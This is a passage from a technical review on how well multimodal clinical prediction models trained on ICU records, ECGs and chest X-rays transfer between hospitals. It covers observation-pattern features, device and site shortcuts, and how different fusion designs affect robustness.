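A variable must be dropped if its meaning cannot be matched between hospitals, which is why Pike dropped ventilation status and the Glasgow Coma Scale. Uddin and colleagues dropped medicines but kept the coma scale, although its coverage was poorer in eICU. Their model had an AUROC of 0.852 for eICU patients with a recorded coma score and 0.775 for those without one. APACHE IVa, an established severity score that includes its own neurological assessment, had AUROCs of 0.788 and 0.795 in the same two groups. This suggests that patients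 without a coma score were no harder to rank, and that the model probably did worse on them because it lacked information.

Dropping the scale may reduce performance less than this gap suggests. Pike's best model had an AUROC of 0.819 in eICU without it, about the same as Uddin and colleagues' decision-tree model with it, although the two studies differ in other ways. Developers can reasonably keep a variable that has the same meaning across hospitals but is recorded for fewer patients in some, as long as they report results separately for patients who lack it. They need other methods when a whole modality, such as all X-rays, is missing.

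### What data standards solve

Two common standards reduce the work of mapping. The OMOP common data model gives hospitals one set of tables and a shared vocabulary, so researchers can run the same query at each. This makes it mainly useful for assembling training data. FHIR lets working systems exchange records, and is mainly useful for supplying a model with data during care. For example, it can deliver a laboratory result with its code, value, unit and time.

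Neither standard settles the clinical choices described above. In *ACROSS uses OMOP-CDM and AI to create a unified, multicentric sepsis monitoring*, Despraz, Riba Grognuz and colleagues describe using OMOP to build a sepsis system for Swiss hospitals. They report that OMOP still needs concepts for sepsis time zero, sepsis labels, and a model's predictions and version.

*A common longitudinal intensive care unit data format (CLIF) for critical illness* (2025) describes an open format for intensive care data, covering laboratory values, vital signs, ventilator settings, medication doses and bedside charting. According to the CLIF Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, notes and images will follow once the format for these data is mature, so developers of multimodal models must still link them themselves. A shared format also does not remove differences in how often hospitals measure their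 patients.

### Why observation patterns predict outcomes

The observation pattern is when and how often staff measured something, rather than the value they found. It predicts outcomes because staff take more measurements from patients they are worried about. Hospitals routinely collect blood in the early morning to have results ready for doctors' rounds, so a test at another hour often means someone was concerned. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the hour at which a doctor orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. The effect extends well beyond a few tests. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined how care processes affect the predictive value of 272 common laboratory tests at two large Boston hospitals.

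These patterns can be mistaken for biological effects. Researchers first attributed a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients to the body clock, but later traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of sicker patients.

The link between a test order and a patient's risk depends on when doctors at that hospital order the test. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients at one hospital die, and that doctors order a lactate test for 80 of those who die and 180 of those who survive. The risk of death is 31% for tested patients (80 of 260) and 2.7% for untested patients (20 of 740). A second hospital has 1,000 patients with the same risks but tests everyone on admission. A model trained at the first hospital to predict death only from whether a patient was tested would give every patient at the second a risk of 31%, about three times the true average of 10%.

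Filling in missing values does not remove the information in the measurement pattern. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a separate neural network to fill in missing laboratory values, but the prediction model could still partly access the pattern. Yes/no markers for missing values, like those in Mamandipoor and colleagues' model, provide it directly. Even a maximum partly reflects how often a value was measured, since the highest of 48 heart rates will usually exceed the highest of 12 from the same patient.

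### Testing whether the patterns transfer

Pike tested how well observation patterns transfer by giving models three progressively larger sets of inputs from the first 48 hours in the ICU. R1 contains mainly the latest values. R2 adds trajectories, which summarize trends, variability and severity over time. R3 adds observation patterns, such as the number and timing of measurements. In the version that Pike matched to eICU, the sets have 41, 325 and 500 inputs.

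The models were trained on 7,762 Boston patients to predict death in hospital. Pike then tested them on 21,682 later patients at the same hospital and on 43,878 patients at 204 eICU hospitals. The main measure was log loss (lower is better). Predicting the average death rate for every eICU patient would give a log loss of about 0.373.

| Inputs | AUROC, later Boston patients | Log loss, later Boston patients | AUROC, eICU | Log loss, eICU |
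|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: latest values | 0.849 | 0.298 | 0.790 | 0.309 |
| R2: adds trajectories | 0.870 | 0.284 | 0.819 | 0.294 |
| R3: adds observation patterns | 0.876 | 0.279 | 0.818 | 0.295 |

Trajectories helped in both Boston and eICU. Observation patterns helped in Boston but not in eICU, where log loss increased by an average of 0.0011 (95% confidence interval −0.0009 to 0.0036). With each eICU hospital weighted equally, log loss was 0.0034 higher for R3 than for R2 (0.0004 to 0.0064). Among the 79 hospitals with enough patients and deaths for a separate comparison, R2 outperformed R1 in 91%, while R3 outperformed R2 in only 57%.

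The result held when Pike resampled the Boston patients 30 times, with replacement, and retrained the models each time, so an unlucky training sample does not explain it. In eICU, R2 beat R1 in all 30 repeats, but R3 beat R2 in only 11. Trajectories also improved three kinds of decision-tree model, but not penalised logistic regression, which got worse as the number of inputs grew. The benefit therefore depends partly on the method.

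The result was different when Pike trained the models on eICU patients.

| Training patients | Test patients | Change in log loss from R2 to R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Later Boston | −0.0056 |
| Boston | eICU | +0.0011 |
| eICU | eICU hospitals left out of training | −0.0040 |
| eICU | Earlier Boston | −0.0054 |
| eICU | Later Boston | −0.0038 |
| eICU, reduced to 7,762 | Earlier Boston | −0.0084 |
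| eICU, reduced to 7,762 | Later Boston | −0.0020 |

Observation patterns learned from many hospitals therefore did transfer, even when the model was trained on no more patients than the original Boston model. Adding the later Boston patients to the Boston training data gave no clear benefit in eICU. Pike suggests that a model needs to see varied measurement practices to learn which patterns hold generally. This is plausible but unproven, because eICU also differs from Boston in its patients and definitions. The evidence for transfer out of eICU also comes from a single hospital.

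According to Pike, two other 2026 studies also cast doubt on observation patterns. Yamamoto and colleagues, in *Observation-process features are associated with larger domain shift in sepsis mortality prediction*, found that such inputs weakened model transfer between MIMIC-IV and eICU. This agrees with Pike's result for the Boston-trained models, but it comes from the same databases, so it adds little independent support. Zou and colleagues found that observation patterns added little to trajectories in predicting acute kidney injury in the ICU.

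### When measurements become sparser

Pike also removed measurements from the eICU records to test how this affected the Boston-trained models' predictions. In one experiment, Pike kept about a quarter of each patient's measurements. Log loss was 0.007 lower for R2 and 0.043 lower for R3 when that quarter was spread over the full 48 hours than when it was chosen at random. In another, Pike deleted the last 12 hours of measurements, as might happen if a data connection failed. This raised log loss by 0.007 for R2 and 0.032 for R3 compared with deleting the same number at random. A model with observation patterns is therefore much more sensitive to when measurements occur than one without them.

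Retraining on sparse records can restore R3's advantage over R2. Among models trained and tested within eICU, this advantage almost disappeared when Pike removed half of the measurements from the test records. When he removed three quarters, R3 was worse by 0.0050. After retraining on equally sparse records, R3 was again better, by 0.0038 and 0.0041. The sparse records still contained useful patterns, and the original models failed because the test records no longer resembled the training records.

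The retrained models performed worse on complete records, where R3's log loss rose by 0.0035 after training on half of the measurements and by 0.0175 after training on a quarter. Recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks without retraining, also recovered some of the benefit, but R3 remained worse than R2 when the last 12 hours were missing. Pike obtained better predictions by combining the Boston-trained R2 and R3 models. As measurements became sparser, the fitted weight on R3 fell from 0.50 with complete records to 0.26 with half of the measurements and 0.09 with a quarter.

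### A rule for keeping observation patterns

Developers who have data from only one hospital should leave observation patterns out of a model intended for use elsewhere. This means removing counts, times since the last measurement and missing-value markers, but keeping trajectories.

Developers with data from many hospitals should train the model with and without observation patterns, meaning when and how often patients are measured. They should keep these inputs only if they lower log loss at hospitals left out of training, both averaged over all patients and averaged with each hospital weighted equally. The target hospital should also measure its patients at similar times and about as often as the training hospitals do. If its practice later changes or a data connection fails, staff can switch to the version without these inputs until the developers retrain the full model.

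## Checking biosignals and images for device and site effects

Harmonising the structured record leaves the raw signals unchanged. ECG voltages and X-ray pixel values depend on the machine and its settings as well as on the patient, and an encoder can learn to recognise either.

### How one patient can produce different signals

ECG machines sample the heart's voltage at different rates. Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG*, trained a model to detect a weakly pumping heart on New York ECGs stored at 250 samples per second (250 Hz), and tested it on Boston ECGs stored at 500 Hz. CODE-15%, a Brazilian dataset used to pre-train their encoder, contains recordings from two makers' machines, sampled at 300 to 600 Hz and lasting 7 to 10 seconds. If software reads a 250 Hz recording as though it were 500 Hz, a heart rate of 70 looks like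 140. Resampling corrects the timing but can't restore detail above 125 Hz, which a 250 Hz recording doesn't capture.

ECG machines also filter the signal. A high-pass filter removes the slow drift caused by breathing, a low-pass filter removes muscle noise, and a notch filter removes mains interference at 50 or 60 Hz. Diagnostic machines typically keep frequencies from about 0.05 to 150 Hz, while bedside monitors often keep only 0.5 to 40 Hz. The narrower band gives a steadier trace, but it blunts sharp spikes and can distort the ST segment, which doctors check for signs of a heart attack.

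Placing electrodes one rib space too high on the chest changes the shape of the ECG waves. Monitors use fewer electrodes than a twelve-lead ECG, and the patient's movements add noise. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) compares models given all twelve leads with the same models given one or two. With lead I alone, the score of ECGFounder, a public ECG encoder, fell from 95.5 to 79.4 on CODE-15% and from 72.6 to 19.7 on PTB-XL, a German dataset with many more diagnoses. Zhou and colleagues note that the intervals ECG machines calculate differ markedly between devices, so they are not a safe substitute for the waveform. Many monitors also automatically rescale the height of an oximeter's pulse trace, and the error in the oxygen reading can vary with skin colour.

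X-rays vary with the detector and the manufacturer's processing, which alters contrast and sharpness. Staff use portable machines for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. These machines usually send the beam from front to back (the AP projection) instead of from back to front (PA), which makes the heart look larger. A model can therefore learn to associate AP images with sicker patients. Many images also show left/right markers, text, tubes and drains.

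### The hospital shortcut in chest X-ray models

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained the same kind of convolutional network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and kept the Indiana images for external validation. The table shows the AUROC for pneumonia.

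| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on data from both hospitals performed very well on the pooled test, but within each hospital it ranked patients only about as well as the model trained there alone. Its higher pooled score came from ranking patients at one hospital against patients at the other. About 34% of Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH images, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gives an AUROC of 0.861. Labelling may explain part of the difference in pneumonia frequency, because the Mount Sinai software also counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

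A network can use this rule only if it can recognise the hospital. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The metal left/right markers were strong clues but weren't necessary. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

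To isolate the effect of pneumonia frequency, the researchers drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, AUROC rose to 0.899 on the pooled test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The size of the fall is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the false improvement on the pooled test is clear.

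COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined what these detectors learn from chest X-rays. Many developers had taken images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a detector of this kind from 408 positive images, most of them cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative NIH images. It lost half of its predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain. A detector trained on Valencia images also transferred poorly, although its positive and negative images came from the same region. Simpler models, including logistic regression, had the same problem.

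The researchers then edited the images to test which features the detector used. Swapping the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image raised the negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's log-odds by 5.63. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57. These are single examples, but they show that the markers and the patient's position could change the prediction directly.

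External validation can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray projection in outside data, so a detector could keep using either. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes chest drains as a typical shortcut for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drain. A model that relies on drains may do well at every hospital yet miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

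### What current encoders still contain

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a network that others have trained on a large dataset and that can serve as a ready-made encoder. Larger datasets still contain traces of the hospitals and machines that produced them. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained a network to tell four public X-ray datasets apart, which it did almost perfectly. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) also found dataset bias in large, carefully curated X-ray collections.

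Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, tested the representations of 18 public image models on 20,000 X-rays from 79 US sites. A linear classifier using these representations identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, for 86% of images, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common manufacturer. It identified the institution, out of 37, for 47% of images, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common one. Several of the models were trained on tissue slides or ordinary photographs, so a model can retain scanner information without training on X-rays.

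ECG encoders vary more in how strongly they group recordings by dataset. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ran four public datasets from three continents through several encoders and examined each ECG's ten nearest neighbours in the representation. For ECG-JEPA, essentially all neighbours came from the same dataset as the ECG itself. For ECGFounder, about 71% did, still far above the 25% expected if four equally large datasets were fully mixed. ECGFounder also classified heart conditions better. Because the datasets differ in their patients as well as their machines, clustering by dataset does not prove a device effect.

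### Looking for the site signal

A developer can repeat this test on any encoder by training a classifier, like the membership model described earlier, to predict the site from the encoder's output. Using equal numbers from each site makes the chance level easy to interpret. The developer should also repeat the test among patients with the same diagnosis and similar ages, since the classifier may otherwise detect differences between patients rather than between devices.

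Developers with data from only one hospital can compare its departments or machines. Zech and colleagues' network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department. The researchers later found that the wards and emergency department used machines from different makers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%), so even a model for use at one hospital could rely on these image differences to predict pneumonia.

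For X-rays, the analyst should cover the borders, markers and text and run the unchanged model again, then repeat this with random areas of the same size as a control. If covering the borders, markers and text changes the predicted risks much more than covering random areas does, the model used those features. The analyst can also train a new model only on the borders. If it can predict the disease, the dataset contains a shortcut. A model that passes these tests may still rely on site effects elsewhere in the image. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs before classifying them and still found signs of dataset bias.

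For ECGs, the analyst can make several versions of each recording: one reduced to 250 Hz and restored to 500 Hz, one filtered to 0.5–40 Hz, one with added mains noise and one with missing leads. Every version comes from the same recording, so any difference in predicted risk is due to the alteration. The analyst should report the typical change in log-odds and the share of patients whose predicted risk crosses the alarm threshold. Recording the same patients on both hospitals' machines would be a better test, because simulations include only the differences that the analyst anticipated.

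Researchers should also report AUROC, calibration and alarms separately for each device. Pooled results can mislead, as Zech and colleagues' table shows, and so can a single measure. In Zhou and colleagues' study, AUROC fell only from 0.884 in New York to 0.868 in Boston, but the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, fell from 0.645 to 0.536. The hospitals also differed in their patients and in how the researchers determined the outcome, so differences between devices may explain little of this fall.

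### Testing whether predictions depend on the device

A model may contain site information without using it to make predictions. In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test whether the model uses it. The analyst trains two simple prediction layers on the same frozen encoder. The exposed layer learns from the original data, in which device and diagnosis are linked. The control layer learns from the same data, reweighted to remove that link.

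The analyst then tests both layers on the same new patients, first with the original link between device and diagnosis and then with the link reversed. Suppose that device A recorded 80 healthy and 20 sick patients, and device B recorded 20 healthy and 80 sick ones. Giving A's healthy patients and B's sick patients a weight of 1/4, and everyone else a weight of 4, reverses the link. Each device and each diagnosis still counts for 100 patients. The result is:

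excess loss = (fall in the exposed layer's AUROC) − (fall in the control layer's AUROC)

Only the weights change, so a clearly positive excess loss means the exposed layer relies on the device or on something correlated with it.

Mussabayeva and colleagues first checked the method on brain recordings (EEGs) in which they had deliberately created a shortcut, and found an excess loss of about 0.2. They then applied it to 8,888 ECGs from two devices in PTB-XL. In this sample, 82% of the ECGs from one device were normal, compared with 29% from the other. As a possible remedy, they removed the single direction in the representation that best separated the devices among patients with the same diagnosis.

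| Measure | ECGFounder | CLEF-Small |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for identifying the device, within diagnosis | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Excess loss | 0.023 | 0.060 |
| Excess loss after the remedy | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| Ordinary AUROC lost through the remedy | 0.004 | 0.039 |

The device was easier to identify from ECGFounder's representation, but CLEF-Small's predictions depended more on the device. A site classifier's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the site signal will do. Removing a direction from the representation to reduce this effect worked for ECGFounder. For CLEF-Small, it lowered performance by far more than the 0.01 that the researchers had decided to tolerate, because the removed direction also carried information about the heart.

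A model given only age, sex and recording year had an excess loss of 0.061, so much of the link between device and diagnosis in this test probably came from differences in patients and recording period rather than from the hardware itself. The test needs both healthy and sick patients from every device, so it could not have worked on the early COVID-19 datasets, in which each source had only one kind of patient.

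### What harmonisation and augmentation can remove

Harmonisation works best on known technical differences. Developers can resample all ECGs to one rate, apply the narrowest filter used at any of the hospitals, keep only the leads that all of them record, correct reversed X-rays and crop out text. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, a free tool that standardises X-rays and suggests which ones to check by hand. Each step has a drawback. For example, filtering every ECG to a monitor's narrower range discards diagnostic detail from the better machines.

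Augmentation randomly varies the training data, for instance by changing an X-ray's contrast or adding noise to an ECG, so that the model learns to ignore such changes. It protects only against the variations that developers include, and some variations destroy useful information. Randomly rescaling an ECG's voltage, for example, hides the high voltages that can indicate a thickened heart muscle.

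Neither method corrects for differences in which patients each hospital admits or how it labels them, and neither removes the link between chest drains and pneumothorax. Developers should therefore rerun the site classifier after harmonising. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) sets up such a test for three mammography datasets. All the images go through the same preparation, so a classifier that can still tell the datasets apart must be using differences that the preparation did not remove. If the excess loss also remains high, the developer needs training data in which the device and the outcome are less closely linked.

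### How much the added signal is worth

A new modality brings its own device effects, so its benefit at the development hospital should be large enough to remain after some loss at other hospitals. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (López Alcaraz, López Moran et al., 2026) measured this benefit for ECGs in 27,062 Boston intensive care patients. Its neural network predicted 33 outcomes, first from routine data alone and then with the ECG waveform added. The average AUROC rose from 0.858 to 0.865, and the improvement was statistically significant for 14 outcomes.

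The average AUROC gain of 0.007 from adding the ECG would disappear if a different ECG machine lowered the combined model's AUROC by the same amount. A model without the ECG would be unaffected. ECGFounder's excess loss of 0.023 was more than three times as large as this gain. That loss was measured on another task, with the link between device and diagnosis completely reversed, which is a harsher change than most moves between hospitals, but a third of it would be enough to cancel the gain. The effect of a faulty ECG on the combined risk also depends on the fusion design.

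The average conceals large differences between outcomes.

| Outcome | Routine data | With ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Severe lack of oxygen within 24 hours | 0.665 | 0.759 |
| Cardiac arrest within 24 hours | 0.810 | 0.918 |
| Death in the ICU | 0.846 | 0.881 |
| Invasive ventilation within 24 hours | 0.970 | 0.972 |
| Kidney dysfunction | 0.848 | 0.846 |

An ECG could be worth including in a model that predicts severe lack of oxygen even if a new machine lowered the model's AUROC by several hundredths. The case is weaker for cardiac arrest because the estimated gain is imprecise, with only 204 of the 63,001 ECGs followed by an arrest. For ventilation and kidney dysfunction, the ECG has almost no benefit and adds a possible source of failure.

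Changing the modelling method can also produce a gain that is mistaken for a benefit of the added signal. In the ICU study, replacing decision trees with a neural network raised the average AUROC on routine data from 0.846 to 0.858, nearly twice the gain from adding the ECG. The same group's earlier emergency-department study changed the method and added the ECG waveform at the same time, and AUROC rose from 0.837 to 0.912. When Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues kept the trees and added only intervals and angles measured from the ECG, AUROC rose to 0.866. These measurements hold less information than the full waveform, so the waveform could contribute more than this comparison suggests.

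Developers should compare models with and without the new signal, using the same method and patients, separately for each outcome. They should then repeat the comparison with resampled, re-filtered and incomplete versions of the signal. If the gain from adding the signal disappears under changes that the target hospital's machines could plausibly cause, the model without it is the better one to transfer.

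## Choosing how to combine the data types

A new ECG machine or X-ray detector affects a multimodal model's risk estimate only through the fusion step, where the data types are combined, so the design of that step partly determines how well the model transfers to other hospitals. Predicting separately from each data type and then combining the predictions makes a fault easier to contain and repair. Combining the data types earlier lets the model learn how findings interact, for example that a shadow on an X-ray is more worrying in a patient with a fever.

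### Late fusion when a scanner changes

Late fusion combines separate predictions, for instance through the weighted average that Hayat and colleagues describe. On the log-odds scale it is:

z = (1 − w) × z_EHR + w × z_image

Here w is the weight of the image, between 0 and 1. Suppose a patient's records give log-odds of death of −1 (a risk of 27%) and her X-ray gives 0.5 (62%). The hospital then buys a new scanner whose images look different, and the image model's log-odds for the same patient rise to 2.5 (92%).

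| Way of combining the predictions | Risk with the old scanner | Risk with the new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the log-odds, equal weights | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Average of the log-odds, image weight 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Average of the two risks | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Sum of the log-odds | 0.38 | 0.82 |

If a scanner fault adds 2 to the image model's log-odds, summing the models' log-odds raises the total by the full 2. A weighted average of the log-odds rises by 1 if the image weight is 0.5, and by 0.4 if it is 0.2. Averaging the predicted risks instead limits the error, because the image model's risk cannot exceed 100%. A low image weight reduces the harm from bad images, but also the benefit from good ones.

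Late fusion makes this kind of fault fairly easy to fix. Staff who discover that the new scanner adds 2 to the image's log-odds can subtract 2 from that score without changing the records model. Correcting only the final risk would work if every patient's X-ray came from the new scanner, but it would make the risks too low for any patients still scanned on the old one.

Hayat and colleagues say the main practical restriction is that every modality needs labels for the same outcome. For example, X-rays labelled only with radiology findings cannot train the image half of a late-fusion mortality model.

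### Joining representations

Concatenation, which joins the encoders' outputs end to end, is the simplest form of joint fusion. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout (2025), in *MIND*, write it as ŷ = g(z_A, z_B), where z_A and z_B are the two outputs and g is the fusion layer. A single loss trains the encoders and the fusion layer together.

Whether this differs much from late fusion depends on the fusion layer. If it is a single linear layer, the log-odds are:

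z = w_EHR · h_EHR + w_image · h_image + b

Here h_EHR and h_image are the two lists of numbers, and each dot means multiplying each number in a list by its weight and adding up the results. The formula adds one score from the records to one from the image. This is the same form as late fusion by addition, except that the two halves are trained together.

The fusion labels in papers therefore do not reliably describe the design. *When Does Multimodal Learning Help in Healthcare?* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "late fusion" for a model that concatenates representations and trains the encoders and classifier together, which is joint fusion. The "late fusion" model of Zhu and colleagues adds the log-odds from separate modality networks, but also trains those networks together.

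MedFuse, designed by Hayat and colleagues, instead joins the representations with an LSTM. A projection layer first shortens the X-ray's list of 512 numbers to 256, the length of the records' list. The LSTM then processes the records' list followed by the X-ray's, and a classifier converts its final state into a risk. Because the LSTM updates its summary of the records when it processes the image, the image's effect can depend on what the records contain. Hayat and colleagues train the X-ray encoder beforehand on 14 radiology findings, so they can use images that have no matching ICU record.

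### Evidence that exists only in combination

Zhu and colleagues give an example in which making a separate prediction from each measurement loses all the useful information. Half of the patients are sick. Two measurements, x₁ and x₂, each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both sick and healthy patients. The correlation between them is 0.8 in sick patients and −0.8 in healthy patients.

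x₁ has the same distribution in both groups, so a model that uses only x₁ gives every patient a risk of 50%. The same is true of x₂. Any rule that combines these two predictions is therefore wrong half the time.

A joint model can use the product of the measurements. With ρ = 0.8, the log-odds of disease are:

2ρx₁x₂ / (1 − ρ²) = 4.44 × x₁x₂

A patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 has a 99% risk of disease, while one with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 has a 1% risk. The best rule is to predict disease when the two measurements have the same sign. Its error is arccos(0.8)/π, or 0.205.

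Zhu and colleagues draw this conclusion only for fusion of separate predictions. If one modality records both measurements, that modality's model can find the link between them. Joint training is not always enough. A concatenation model with one linear layer still adds a score for x₁ to a score for x₂, and the version with the lowest log loss predicts a 50% risk for everyone, because neither measurement is informative alone. The model needs at least one nonlinear layer after it combines the modalities.

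The joint rule's reliability also depends on how the modalities relate to each other. If the two correlations were swapped at the target hospital, the rule's error would rise from 0.205 to 0.795, while the error of the separate predictions would stay at 0.5. A complete reversal is unlikely, but different admission rules can change this relationship even when each modality looks the same on its own.

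### Gates and attention

A gate decides for each patient how much weight the image receives:

h = (1 − g) × h_EHR + g × h_image

The model calculates g, a number between 0 and 1, from the two representations, usually with a small linear layer followed by the logistic function, which also turns log-odds into a risk. The two representations must have the same length. If the training data include blurred X-rays, the gate can learn to give them a low weight and rely on the records instead.

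The gate's inputs can shift too. Suppose a gate works on the log-odds in the scanner example and gives the image a weight, g, of 0.2 with the old scanner. If the new images also raise g to 0.5, the predicted risk rises from 0.33 to 0.68, whereas it would rise to 0.43 if g stayed at 0.2. Developers can check for this problem before any outcomes are known by comparing the distribution of g at the two hospitals.

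Cross-modal attention assigns weights to parts of a modality. Hooman, Larson and Wu (2026), in *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, apply it to structured records, clinical notes and chest X-rays. When the X-ray informs the records, each hour of the records supplies a query (Q), and each region of the image supplies a key (K) and a value (V), all of them lists of numbers. The output is:

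softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

The product QKᵀ measures how well each query matches each key, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If one hour's scores for three image regions are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are 79%, 11% and 11%. The model mixes the regions' values in these proportions and adds the result to the representation of that hour. If the image encoder supplies a single summary list instead of several regions, its weight is always 1, and the formula reduces to a fixed linear transformation.

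Attention between two data types gives different results depending on which one informs the other. Hooman and colleagues therefore build ten routes: one for each of the three modalities, six for the ordered pairs and one for all three together. The model then weights the routes separately for each patient and outcome.

In their test on 6,677 Boston ICU stays, the AUROC for predicting death was 0.70 when the model averaged the representations, 0.72 with late fusion, 0.77 with a gated design called MoE-Health and 0.80 with the ten routes. The ten-route model's AUROC fell to 0.75 when plain concatenation of each pair replaced cross-attention. All the models used the same encoders, but the simple models may have been weak, since Yin and colleagues reached 0.821 on a similar group of Boston patients with structured records alone.

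### Separating shared from specific information

Records and images contain some of the same information. Both may reflect fluid in the lungs, for instance, but only the records contain a kidney test and only the image shows the shape of the heart. In DrFuse, Yin and colleagues divide each modality's representation into a shared part and a part specific to that modality. Training pushes the shared parts from the records and the image towards the same distribution, so that either can substitute for the other. An attention layer then weights the modalities for each patient and disease.

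A design of this kind must keep the information that only some modalities contain. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which three modalities all record a factor unrelated to the disease, but only two record a factor that depends on it. A model that keeps only what all three have in common discards all the evidence about the disease. Their encoder therefore has seven blocks: one for information common to all three modalities, three for information common to each pair, and three for information found in only one.

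Information shared across data types is not necessarily more trustworthy. In the earlier Alzheimer's example, the shared information could reflect the age shortcut as easily as the disease.

Zhu and colleagues also tested this separation across databases by training the same network to predict death with and without the loss terms that organise shared and specific information. These terms raised AUROC from 0.782 to 0.788 when the model moved from eICU to MIMIC-IV, and from 0.777 to 0.783 in the other direction. The standard deviations across repeated training runs were larger than these gains, at 0.011 to 0.018, so the benefit is uncertain.

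### Why one modality dominates training

Forty-eight hours of records contain hourly trends, while an X-ray captures one moment. When a model is trained on both together, it often learns to predict from the records quickly, and its image encoder then learns little. This problem is called modality imbalance.

This happens because the image encoder receives smaller corrections during training once the records alone predict the outcome well. With log loss, the correction is proportional to the difference between the predicted risk and the outcome. For a patient who died, a predicted risk of 50% leaves an error of 0.5. If the records alone have raised the prediction to 90%, the error is 0.1, and the image encoder receives a fifth of the correction even if it has learned nothing yet. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout cite earlier findings that multimodal networks rely mainly on whichever modality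 is fastest to learn from, and that different modalities begin to overfit at different times.

One remedy is to strengthen the weak modality. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout give each encoder its own prediction layer and add up five losses:

L = L_fusion + L_EHR + L_image + ω_EHR × D_EHR + ω_image × D_image

L_image compares the image encoder's own prediction with the outcome, so the encoder keeps learning however informative the records are. D_image compares that prediction with the average prediction of several "teacher" networks trained on images alone. A larger ω_image puts more emphasis on the image. The teachers can also learn from patients who lack the other modality. For predicting death, only 4,885 training stays had both modalities, compared with 124,671 training X-rays in total.

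AUG also strengthens the weak modality, according to Yin and colleagues. It uses boosting, in which each new round of training focuses on the errors left by earlier rounds. InfoReg instead identifies an early phase of training in which the information-rich modality tends to crowd out the other, and slows that modality's learning during this phase.

Balancing could help or harm transfer. A better-trained image encoder may detect more real signs of disease. But if balancing raises the image's weight in the scanner example from 0.2 to 0.5, the same fault shifts the combined log-odds by 1 instead of 0.4. Results from one hospital cannot show which effect is larger.

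### LeMoF and the choice of encoder layer

Most fusion designs use only the last layer of each encoder. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LeMoF*, argue that earlier layers also contain useful information. The early layers of an ECG encoder respond to local details, such as the shape of a single wave, while later layers represent more abstract patterns. LeMoF predicts length of stay in intensive care from structured records and ECGs in six steps:

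1. Each encoder has three levels, and a separate layer makes a prediction from each level.
2. For each modality, a logistic formula combines the three predictions into one.
3. The method calculates how much each level's prediction contributes to that formula. It uses Shapley values, which average the change in output from adding one input to every possible combination of the others. The level with the largest contribution becomes the modality's "best level".
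4. Another logistic formula combines four predictions: the combined prediction and the best-level prediction from each modality.
5. Cross-modal attention links the best-level representations of the ECG and the records in both directions, and produces a second overall prediction.
6. A last logistic formula combines the predictions from steps 4 and 5.

LeMoF uses a form of late fusion in step 4 and a form of joint fusion in step 5, and learns how much weight to give each.

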